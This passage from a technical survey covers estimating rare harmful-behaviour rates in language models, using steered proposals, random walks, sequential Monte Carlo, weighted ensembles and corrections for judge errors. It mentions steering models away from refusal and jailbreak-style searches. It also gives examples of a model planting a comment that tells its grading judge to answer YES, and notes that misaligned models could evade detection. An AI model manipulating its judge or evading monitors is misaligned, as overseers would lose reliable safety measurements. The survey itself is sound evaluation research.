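|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge could have made a mistake on any of the 10,000 responses to each request, so some of these hits may be false. Still, the number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more.

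### No single logit to follow

ITGIS and MHIS use the gradient of the target logit to find prompts that trigger the behaviour. This works because the behaviour depends on one number at one position, and that number changes smoothly with the prompt's token vectors. Harmful responses have no equivalent number, because many different texts would count as harmful and they need not share any particular token. The model also samples each response one token at a time, which blocks the gradient, and a judge then labels the finished response as harmful or not.

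The query risk Q(c) still has a gradient. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge marks response x as showing the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The gradient is the average of h(x) · ∇ log p(x | c) over responses sampled from the model. Responses without the behaviour contribute zero, so if Q(c) is 10⁻⁶, it takes about a million samples on average to get a nonzero gradient estimate. Naive sampling would find the behaviour with the same number of samples.

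Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the jailbreak search that inspired the MHIS step, avoids this by fixing a short opening in which the model agrees to help and following the gradient of that opening's probability. But the opening is only a stand-in for the behaviour, because a model may agree and then write something harmless, or help without agreeing first. To estimate the risk of a whole response, researchers have turned to other guidance, mainly the model's activations, scores for finished text and forecasts made partway through a response.

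### Weights over hundreds of tokens

Importance sampling carries over to whole responses without any change in the formula. One samples responses from a proposal q that misbehaves more often than the original model p, and gives each response showing the behaviour the weight

w(x) = ∏ p(x_t | c, x₁ … x_{t−1}) / q(x_t | c, x₁ … x_{t−1}), taken over all tokens t.

The ideal proposal is now the original model restricted to responses that show the behaviour. The importance weight has one factor per response token, so small mismatches between the actual and ideal proposals compound, as they do for long prompts. If the KL divergence from the ideal proposal to the actual one is only 0.01 nats (natural-log units) per token, it adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, and Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives a sample size of about e⁵, or 150. Over 5,000 tokens it adds up to 50 nats, and the rule gives about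 5 × 10²¹ samples.

Naive sampling needs about 1/Q(c) samples however long the response is. For a risk of 10⁻⁶, that is about a million samples, or 13.8 nats on a log scale. A proposal with a mismatch of 0.01 nats per token would therefore do worse than naive sampling on responses of more than about 1,400 tokens.

The mismatch doesn't have to grow with length, though. If the proposal generates only an opening and the original model generates the rest, all the later factors in the weight are exactly 1. Let ψ be the probability that the original model shows the behaviour when continuing from that opening. The rest of the response then adds only ln(1/ψ) nats to the mismatch, averaged over openings from the ideal proposal. If ψ is always one half, that is about 0.7 nats for a response of any length. So it may be enough for the proposal to get the opening right, provided the opening largely determines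 whether the behaviour occurs.

### Sampling from a steered copy

Angell and colleagues build their proposal from the model under test using activation steering, which shifts the model's activations along a fixed direction as it runs. They compute the direction from the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, so no training is needed. An adjustable strength sets the size of the shift. For the harmful requests, the shift makes the model less likely to refuse.

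Strong steering makes harmful responses common, but the original model may be very unlikely to produce many of them. Drawing each token from a mixture of the original model, with weight α, and the steered model, with weight 1 − α, keeps the proposal closer to the original. Switching back to the original model after a set number of tokens also does this.

Mixing ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original model can, which an unbiased estimate requires. It also limits each token's factor in the weight to 1/α. But these limits multiply across tokens, so if α is 0.1, the limit for a 500-token response is 10⁵⁰⁰. Kim and colleagues avoided this multiplication by mixing distributions over whole arithmetic problems. For long responses, switching back to the original model is more useful, since only the tokens before the switch affect the weight.

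That leaves three settings to choose: the steering strength, α and the switching point. Angell and colleagues chose them with the cross-entropy method, which Kim and colleagues also used. They generated responses under randomly chosen settings, had the judge mark them, and picked the combination that maximised the average of

w(x) · h(x) · log q(x).

This favours proposals that give high probability to harmful responses, weighting each response by its probability under the original model. Evaluating a new combination takes one forward pass per stored response and no further sampling. The team used a tenth of the requests for this search and kept one proposal per model. On every model, the chosen proposal had a lower mean squared error than proposals with other steering strengths.

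Steering uses the model's activations only to change which responses get sampled, and the importance weights correct for that change. A poor steering direction therefore makes the estimate noisier but leaves its expected value unchanged, whereas in QLD a false assumption about the activations makes the estimate wrong.

That guarantee applies to the average over many runs. A single run will usually give too low an estimate if steering misses the kinds of harmful response that the original model is more likely to give, just as the "blue" proposal missed the "green" prompts.

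### What the steered estimates were checked against

In the main test, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses per request from the proposal, and most of the resulting estimates agreed with naive estimates from 10,000 responses. Across their benchmarks, they report matching the naive estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they say that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 naive samples would have a 5% chance of including even one harmful response. These figures leave out the pass through the original model that each weight requires and the responses used to search for settings.

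They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), which ordinary-looking questions can bring out. They used 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

The 10,000-response estimates are themselves imprecise when they are low. An estimate of 10⁻³ is based on ten harmful responses and has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. An estimate of 10⁻⁴ is based on one, and its interval is from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which naive sampling found no harmful responses, which leaves about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B and about 85 for Phi-4. This also skews the remaining requests toward overestimates.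 If the true risk is 10⁻⁵, naive sampling finds no harmful response 90% of the time, and when it does find one, the estimate is at least ten times too high.

Some of the importance sampling estimates are far too low for any of these references to confirm. On one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5.0 × 10⁻¹². A few hundred samples can produce an estimate this low if every harmful response among them has a tiny weight. The risk may be that low, or steering may have produced only unlikely kinds of harmful response and missed the more likely ones. Finding no harmful response in 10,000 naive samples wouldn't show which is true, because it would only put the risk below about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

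Rewording a request also often changed its estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. For the request with the estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², the riskiest paraphrase was estimated at 1.5 × 10⁻³. If that higher estimate is right, the average risk over the original and its 25 paraphrases is at least about 6 × 10⁻⁵, roughly ten million times the estimate for the original alone.

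The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, but naive sampling confirmed that the difference was large. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 responses each, replacing the original wording with the riskiest paraphrase raised the share of requests with a harmful response from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A query risk therefore applies only to one exact wording. Estimating the overall P would require query risks for many prompts drawn from D.

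Steering requires access to the model's weights. All five models tested were non-reasoning models answering a single message. Angell and colleagues give one formula for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and another for conversations with several turns, but they tested neither. In the reasoning formula, the judge reads only the final answer, but the importance weight is computed over both the reasoning and the answer. A proposal that steered throughout 5,000 tokens of reasoning would therefore have the compounding problem. Switching back to the original model early would limit the compounding, but that model might then return to a refusal as it reasons.

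### A walk through completions

Another approach takes a random walk through the model's responses, much as MHIS walks through prompts. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give each response x a score φ(x) and sample from the "tilted" distribution

p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( −λ φ(x) ).

When λ is zero, this is the original model. Negative values of λ favour high scores, and positive values favour low ones. Each step is the cut-and-rewrite move described earlier for prompts. The model's probabilities cancel again, so whether a step is accepted depends on how it changes the score.

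To recover the original probabilities, Dorman and colleagues pool samples from many values of λ. A response from the pool gets the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ_k α_k · exp( −λ_k φ(x) ) / Z_k,

where α_k is the share of samples taken at λ_k, and Z_k is the constant that makes p_λ sum to 1 at that value. Nobody knows these constants in advance, but each sample says something about all of them, so a standard technique from computational chemistry can solve for them together. The weight depends only on the score and has no factor for each token, so it does not grow with the length of the response. Long rewrites can still slow the walk, as they do for prompts.

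The experiment used TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The main results are for 100-token continuations of a single prompt. The two scores were a readability index based on word and sentence length and the log-probability that the model assigned to the continuation. For each score, Dorman and colleagues ran walks with ten biases in each direction, which produced about eight million continuations. They discarded the start of each walk and any stretch that failed a convergence test, which left about seven million. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million continuations directly from the model, which required generating a similar number of tokens.

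Direct sampling left many of the extreme score ranges empty. The walks filled them in and gave estimates orders of magnitude lower, with narrower confidence intervals in the tails. But these estimates had not fully settled. When Dorman and colleagues compared the full walks with their first halves, a few tail values had changed by nearly their own size, so they regard the estimates as probably correct to an order of magnitude. The walks also found an unexpected kind of failure, in which some of the least readable continuations repeat a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, yet the model assigns them quite high probability.

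This approach needs no access to weights or activations, though the interface must be able to continue a partial response. It also needs a score that shows how close a response is to the behaviour. Every text has a readability value, so that score shows whether the walk is getting closer to the extreme. A judge that returns only yes or no gives the same score to every response without the behaviour, so the tilt cannot favour a near miss over an ordinary refusal. Dorman and colleagues say that one would have to construct a smoother, correlated substitute for a property that is almost always absent.

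### Deciding which partial responses to continue

It is also possible to intervene while a response is still being written. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, generate K partial responses side by side. A learned "twist" function ψ_t looks at the first t tokens of each and forecasts how likely the finished response is to show the behaviour. After each new token, a partial response gets the weight

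w_t = [ p(x_t | earlier tokens) / q(x_t | earlier tokens) ] · [ ψ_t / ψ_{t−1} ],

where ψ₀ is set to 1. The algorithm then draws K partial responses in proportion to these weights, with replacement. Promising ones may appear several times in the new set and unpromising ones tend to drop out. At the last token the actual judgement takes the place of the forecast. Averaging the weights at each token and multiplying the averages together gives the estimate of the query risk.

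The procedure resembles multilevel splitting, with successive points in the text as its stages. Each resampling step evens out the weights, which would otherwise become more unequal over a long response. The estimate is unbiased for any twist function, and if its forecasts were perfect, one could choose each token so that every run gave the exact answer. But the twist function needs training for each behaviour, and good examples of a very rare behaviour are hard to find. Repeated copying can also leave all K responses with the same few openings.

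Liu, Wu and colleagues developed a multilevel version in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026). In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, the same group then dropped the learned proposal and adapted a technique from molecular simulation. The original model generates every token, and at regular checkpoints the method sorts the partial responses into groups and sets how many copies of each to continue.

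Suppose there are 1,000 partial responses, each with weight 0.001, in ten groups. One unusual group has ten members and the others have 110 each. Giving every group 100 places means copying members of the unusual group until there are 100, each with weight 0.0001, and reducing each of the other groups to 100 members, each with weight 0.0011. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the final estimate, which is the total weight of the responses that show the behaviour, is unbiased however the responses are grouped.

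A good group contains partial responses that are about equally likely to end up showing the behaviour. Early in a response, a judge has too little text to assess that likelihood, so the method groups partial responses with similar activations. Later, it groups them by the judge's score. As with steering, the activations affect only where the method samples.

The first test estimated the probability that a 33-million-parameter model would continue a children's story with toxic text. The reference probability, from about a million naive samples, was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method had 40 runs of 14,336 samples. The naive sampling row in the table below shows what the binomial formula predicts for the same number of samples.

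| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs giving zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% |
| Steered proposal | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% |
| Weighted ensemble, judge score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then judge score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |

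At this budget, all the specialised methods usually give an estimate above zero, while naive sampling seldom does. But only the version guided by activations varies less than naive sampling, and it needs about half as many samples for the same variance. That row uses one of the better choices of layer, and another choice gave no advantage. The averages are too noisy to rank the methods by accuracy, since even the best one has a standard error of about a quarter of the true value.

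The second test used Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. On three requests with reference risks of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the weighted ensemble's average was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. The steered proposal, in this group's implementation, was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo was off by 54% and 79% on the first two requests and returned zero for the rarest. But these behaviours are common enough to count directly by naive sampling, and the average of five naive runs of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The methods therefore run on a model of this size, but the test doesn't show that any of them outperforms naive sampling on these requests.

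Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes after sampling. On another story prompt, the group lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. The steered proposal and twisted sequential Monte Carlo now gave estimates about 60% too low, because both had concentrated on responses above the old threshold and seldom sampled the milder ones that now counted. The weighted ensemble versions guided by activations were still within about 2% of the reference.

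## What changes when a classifier defines the behaviour?

An event like "the next token is t" needs no interpretation, but deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgement. In most of the whole-response experiments, a judge model made that decision. Wu and Hilton suggested this as a way to get beyond single tokens. For example, to detect the event "M writes buggy code", they proposed giving M's output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains any bugs, and setting C to 1 if the answer ends in YES.

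A classifier can turn almost any property into a formal event. If someone can describe the property to a judge, a computer can evaluate C, and the probability that C equals 1 has a definite value. Naive sampling, importance sampling and splitting can all use the judge's verdict on the finished text, but QLD can't, because a judged event is not a single region of the final activations. The judge has to stay fixed. If its reasoning is random, the same code may get YES on one run and NO on the next, so one has to run the judge at temperature 0 or count its randomness as part of P.

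P is now the probability that GPT-4 answers YES, which can differ from the probability of the behaviour itself. Suppose M writes correct code that includes a comment asking reviewers to end their answer with YES. If GPT-4 complies, the formal event has occurred even though the code has no bug. False positives like this hardly affect the estimate when the behaviour is common, but they can make up nearly all of it when the behaviour is rare.

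### False alarms outnumber the behaviour

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a response that really shows the behaviour. Its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags one that doesn't. If θ is the true rate of the behaviour, then

measured rate = sensitivity · θ + false-positive rate · (1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this classical relation for language model judges. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁷ and the judge catches every real case but also flags one harmless response in ten thousand. In a billion responses, it would flag about 100 real cases and about 100,000 harmless ones. The measured rate would be about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times too high. The table shows what the same judge would report at other true rates.

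| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.01 × 10⁻² | 99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |

Taking more samples only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Improvement is also hard to detect, because if further training reduced the true rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, the measured rate would fall by less than 0.1%. The measured rate still gives an upper bound on the true rate, which can't exceed the measured rate divided by the classifier's sensitivity.

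Real judges can make mistakes much more often than once in ten thousand cases. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs taken from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of about 3%. If a judge with those error rates were used to detect a behaviour with a true rate of 10⁻⁷, about one flag in 370,000 would be correct.

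Plain refusals are probably much easier to judge. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, about 257 of the 313 requests to Olmo-3-7B produced no flags in some 2.57 million responses. If the judge's false-positive rate had been 10⁻⁴ on every request, each request would have had a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless responses. A judge's false-positive rate therefore depends on what it reads, and is likely to be highest on borderline responses. The cut-off of 0.75 was the second highest of the judge's five possible scores. The judge's instructions describe the middle grades as partial help that may be vague or incorrect, so some of the responses counted as harmful may have been of little use.

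Published flag rates can also include false positives. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, which reports that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts, or about 170 responses. If the monitor wrongly flagged one honest response in a thousand, about 100 of those 170 flags would be mistakes.

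### What a search does with the judge's mistakes

When the judge defines the target behaviour, the ideal proposal generates only flagged responses. In the example with a true rate of 10⁻⁷, 99.9% of those are false alarms. A single sample from this proposal would give an estimate of 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times too high.

A search guided by an imperfect judge may settle on whichever of the judge's mistakes is easiest to produce. Angell and colleagues choose their steering settings by how well the proposal covers responses that the judge flags, whether or not the flags are right. Strong steering can garble a model's text, for instance, and a judge scoring sycophancy might give garbled text a high score. Their definition of sycophancy and hallucination excludes such text by also requiring coherence. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait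 and again for coherence, and both scores had to reach 50. This removes incoherent false alarms but not fluent ones.

The search can also hide the judge's mistakes. Suppose someone builds a proposal from examples of the real behaviour, so that half of its responses are real cases and half are ordinary. A run of 1,000 samples contains about 500 ordinary responses, and the judge has about a 5% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. About 95% of runs therefore return 10⁻⁷, the true rate of the behaviour. The other 5% usually contain one false alarm with an importance weight of 2, which raises the estimate to 0.002. These runs give an unbiased estimate of how often the judge flags a response, so the average over many runs is 10⁻⁴.

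A low estimate may mean that the judge makes few mistakes or only that the proposal avoids them. For example, if Angell and colleagues' estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 were right, the judge could make at most five mistakes per trillion responses to that request, a rate no one could check.

### Behaviour the judge misses

If a judge catches 87% of real cases and misses the rest at random, the estimate is 13% too low, which is a small error when the probability is uncertain by a factor of ten. Missing a whole category, such as code back doors that GPT-4 can't recognise, is much worse. Every response of that kind gets C = 0 and adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its importance weight. More samples won't help, and a search guided by the judge's verdicts won't be steered towards these responses. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful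 behaviour that evades detection.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because measuring it requires real examples of the behaviour. At a true rate of 10⁻⁷, a person would have to read ten million ordinary responses, on average, to find one. Testers can write their own examples or collect them from a steered model, but a judge that detects these may still miss the examples that the original model produces.

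### Giving the search something to climb

Even a perfect judge gives a search very little guidance, because a NO doesn't show how close the response came to a YES. A twist function with perfect forecasts would solve this, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that computing those forecasts means summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of ten tokens. Before the first token, the perfect forecast is the same probability that we want to estimate.

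The paper defines the event with a fixed verdict C and uses a separate differentiable score, called a surrogate, to guide how the proposal is trained. For example, the event might be that an agent gains elevated permissions and then runs a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards any delete command would also favour attempts without the permissions. Those get C = 0, so they waste samples but don't bias the estimate. A surrogate that rewards only one of several possible delete commands would do more harm, because the proposal might sample the others too rarely.

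One test used a simple profanity classifier, which adds up a weight for each token and converts the total into a probability. The event occurred when this probability exceeded a cut-off. To get a usable gradient, the surrogate replaced each generated token's weight with the average weight under the proposal's next-token probabilities. The table shows how many samples it took for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value, for ten-token texts and a cut-off of 0.999.

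| Model | Trained proposal | Naive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 64 | 34,858 |
| Gemma-2, 2.6 billion parameters | 384 | 47,311 |

These counts leave out training. In the paper's main experiments, training took 38,400 generated texts per event. If the profanity proposals needed as many, naive sampling would have taken about as much compute at this level of rarity. The classifier is also unusually easy to smooth because it only adds up token weights, and a language model that judges the whole response can't be smoothed in the same way.

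When a language model is the judge, the simplest guide is a graded severity score. GPT-OSS-120B's scale from 0 to 100 can separate a near miss from a flat refusal, but a judge with only five scores may give almost every response a zero. If more than 90% of responses score zero, multilevel splitting can't set a first threshold that only the top 10% reach. Scores computed directly from the text, like RARETRAP's repetition measure, are finer-grained but exist for only a few behaviours.

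Another option is to use the judge's logits. A judge that answers in one word computes a logit for YES and another for NO, and the gap between them can change from response to response even when the verdict is always NO. Measuring this gap requires access to the logits. If the judge reasons before it answers, the gap also depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

A probe, a small classifier trained on the tested model's activations, can give a score after every token, before there is enough text for a judge to assess. But it needs labelled examples of the behaviour, which are scarce, and it may learn to detect something that accompanies the behaviour, such as the topic. A method can also fail even when it has a score to follow. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* also tested the random walk by Dorman and colleagues on whether chosen tokens appeared. The walk had 1.38 times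 as much compute as the trained proposal, but it never hit an event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

The final estimate should use only the original verdict to decide what counts as a hit, whatever guides the search. Importance sampling is then unbiased if its proposal can produce every response in the event, and weighted ensemble sampling also stays unbiased. Splitting discards everything below each threshold, so applying the original verdict at the last level gives the probability that a response is flagged *and* has a high score, which leaves out flagged responses with low scores. Eshra and colleagues avoid this by defining the event as the top of the same scale that guides the search. If a probe guides the search and a separate judge gives the verdict, one would have to show that every flagged response clears the last threshold or separately estimate the probability of flagged responses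 that miss it, which are themselves a rare event.

### Adjusting for known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the measured rate can be rearranged to give the true one:

θ = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges, estimating the two error rates from calibration examples with known labels. It also proposes a way to choose these examples to shorten the confidence interval.

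*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge is hardly better than chance. With rare behaviours, the correction is unstable even for a good judge, because the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. In the running example, it is 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ minus 1.000 × 10⁻⁴. Estimating θ to within 50% would require knowing the false-positive rate to within 5 × 10⁻⁸, which takes about 40 billion harmless responses with human labels. Counting real cases by hand, without the judge, would reach the same accuracy with 40 million responses.

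*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels:

θ = human rate on the calibration set + λ · (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the calibration set).

The constant λ controls how much the judge contributes and is chosen to minimise the variance. At low rates the judge contributes almost nothing. With one real case per thousand flags, the best λ reduces the number of human labels needed by about 0.1%.

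*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to fit the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, from a small human-labelled set and a large judged one. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses an easier problem, testing whether the failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold. But with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and the judge from the example, the test has to distinguish a measured rate of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ from 1.00 × 10⁻⁴. That takes about 400 million judged responses, and a similar number of human labels to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough.

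Showing that a judge's false-positive rate is below 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million harmless examples without a mistake. Calibration sets are usually far smaller. GPT-5.4 made three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4's measured error rates to correct results on 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were the same throughout. These corrections work well when the behaviour is at least about as common as the judge's mistakes, but a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁷ is almost certainly rarer than that.

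Importance sampling makes it harder to defend the assumption that the classifier's error rates are constant. The proposal produces a different mix of responses than the original model does, so error rates measured on one mix may not apply to the other.

### Reading the flagged responses

A more practical correction is to have people read the flagged responses and drop the false alarms. In the running example, naive sampling produces about a thousand flags for every real case, but reading the flags is still far less work than reading ten million responses. The reviewers have to be very accurate, though. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would confirm about ten false alarms for every real case.

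With importance sampling there may be only a few hundred flagged responses to read, and those with the largest weights affect the estimate most. In the earlier example, a run with one false alarm might contain 500 real cases and give an estimate of 0.002. About 99.8% of its flags are right, but the false alarm carries nearly all the weight. If a reviewer reads and rejects that one response, the estimate falls to 10⁻⁷. If there are too many flags to read, reviewers can sample them in proportion to weight and multiply the estimate by the share they confirm. If they confirm 10 out of 50, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ becomes 2 × 10⁻⁷.

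Reviewers can also read some of the proposal's unflagged responses. The proposal makes the behaviour more common, so they are more likely to find cases the judge missed, and they can add each one to the estimate with its own weight. They still won't see kinds of behaviour that the proposal never produces.

### Stricter events

One can also choose an event that the judge is unlikely to get wrong. For deceptive alignment, Wu and Hilton suggest a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident. Another option is to count a response only if two judges flag it. If each judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag one in 100 million. At a true rate of 10⁻⁷, about 91% of their joint flags would be real. But judges trained on similar data may well make mistakes on the same responses. If the second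 judge repeated a tenth of the first one's mistakes, only about 1% of the joint flags would be real.

For some kinds of code, an exact test can replace the judge. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing. The model failed when it wrote a plain equality check, which a parser can recognise. For longer functions, they ran tests on the finished code. Both methods let them count failures in large samples without human labels and check their estimates against the counts.

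They estimate failure rates by reversing the effect of fine-tuning. They take the change fine-tuning made to each token's log-probability and push the model in the opposite direction, past the original model, until failures are common. In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 completions failed at the chosen setting. The token probabilities of those failures show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the size of the push, and the method uses that slope to extrapolate linearly back to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts, at rates down to about 10⁻⁵.

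The line may not be straight, so Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same samples by importance sampling. This worked well when failures took only one form, but its estimates were far off on some of the longer functions. In one case, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The straight line gave 1.3 times that rate. Importance sampling gave about 1% of it, because none of the 21 failing programs had appeared among the amplified failures. An exact test removes the judge's mistakes, but the proposal can still miss most of the event's probability.

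The tests also cover only the failures someone thought to write down, so code can pass them and still be insecure in another way. And no parser can determine whether a reply is sycophantic or helps someone commit fraud.

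## Can a distribution fitted to activations predict more than one token?

Most of the methods so far need examples of the behaviour and work poorly when these are hard to find. Activation extrapolation needs only ordinary prompts, but Wu and Hilton, and later Parulekar and Liu, tested it only on single tokens because of the geometry of the final activation.

### Why a single token is a special case

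For each other token, a flat boundary separates the final activations that give token t the higher logit from those that don't. The activations on t's side of every boundary form its acceptance region, where t has the highest logit. This region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

QLD splits an activation into a, the part along one direction, and b, the remainder, and it needs convexity to count its combinations of the two. For a fixed b, changing a moves the activation along a straight line, and each rival typically sets a lower or an upper limit on a. If t beats one rival when a is above 3, another when a is above 5 and a third when a is below 9, then t wins for values between 5 and 9. With any number of rivals, the values of a for which t wins form a single interval, or there are none.

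Wu and Hilton also rely on convexity to choose the direction. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary point, picks a token that scores higher than t there, and moves the point to the boundary where the two tokens tie. It repeats this until t scores higher than every other token, then moves the point 1% closer to the origin and starts again from there. The result is roughly the shortest vector that produces t.

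The same approach covers some events that involve more than one token. If the event is the model outputting any one of five tokens, the five regions don't overlap, so one can estimate each token's probability separately and add them. The approach also extends in principle to an exact phrase at temperature 0. One appends the phrase to every prompt, runs the model once, and reads the final activation at each position where the model predicts a token of the phrase. The model would have written the phrase exactly when every one of those activations lies in its own token's region. For three tokens, these conditions define a convex region in 1,536 dimensions. For a hundred tokens, there are 51,200 dimensions, and 65,536 sample prompts are barely enough to whiten the activations.

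A judged response is different, because a judge would accept a huge number of texts. Each text has its own region in its own space, since changing the first token changes every activation after it. The final activation at the end of the prompt doesn't determine which text the model will write, because the model also uses what it stored at every layer and position of the prompt when it writes later tokens. At temperature 0, two prompts with the same final activation would give the same first token, but the later tokens could differ. At higher temperatures, even everything the model has stored determines only the probability of each response.

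### Splitting in activation space

GA-AMLS, the splitting method by Parulekar and Liu, shows that convexity is not essential. Multilevel splitting needs only a score, and GA-AMLS uses the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token. The method works with the activation just before the model's last normalisation step. Because that step rescales the activation, random moves don't have to preserve its scale.

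GA-AMLS first runs the model on 65,536 ordinary prompts and stores the activations, which it reuses for every target token. A few of the raw coordinates vary by orders of magnitude more than the rest, so GA-AMLS whitens the activations, as QLD does. It then treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The probability of a value above 5 is about 0.2% under this distribution, compared with about 3 × 10⁻⁷ under a standard normal. When Parulekar and Liu tried a normal distribution during tuning, the median loss was about five times higher.

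Each run starts from 2,000 of the stored activations, and about 40% remain after each threshold. Copying these brings the number back to 2,000, and each copy then takes 900 random moves. Each move combines noise with a small step along the gradient of the fitted distribution, towards more typical activations. The usual acceptance rule keeps the copies above the threshold and, in the long run, makes them follow the fitted distribution there.

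Only the rising thresholds push the activations towards the event. The moves don't use the gradient of the target logit, despite the word "gradient" in the method's name. At that survival rate, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 rounds and 36 million moves. Each move requires computing only the last normalisation and the logits, so the rest of the network doesn't have to run again.

### Why the ranking flips

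Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with QLD on all eight of Wu and Hilton's input distributions. The table gives average losses for the raw estimates under two scoring rules, where lower is better. The first treats over- and underestimates about equally. The second is the Itakura–Saito loss, with a small adjustment that keeps it finite for estimates of zero, and penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

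| Model | QLD, symmetric | GA-AMLS, symmetric | QLD, underestimates punished | GA-AMLS, underestimates punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS had a lower symmetric loss than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and about the same loss on the two-layer model. The two methods were close on the two-layer model because of the hexadecimal prompts, where the loss was 273 for GA-AMLS and 66 for QLD. On the other seven distributions, the loss averaged 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution.

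The errors are still large. A method whose estimates were always off by a factor of about 110 would have a symmetric loss of 17, and one whose estimates were always off by a factor of nearly 1,300 would have a loss of 67. The reported losses are averages, so a few very bad estimates can account for much of their size.

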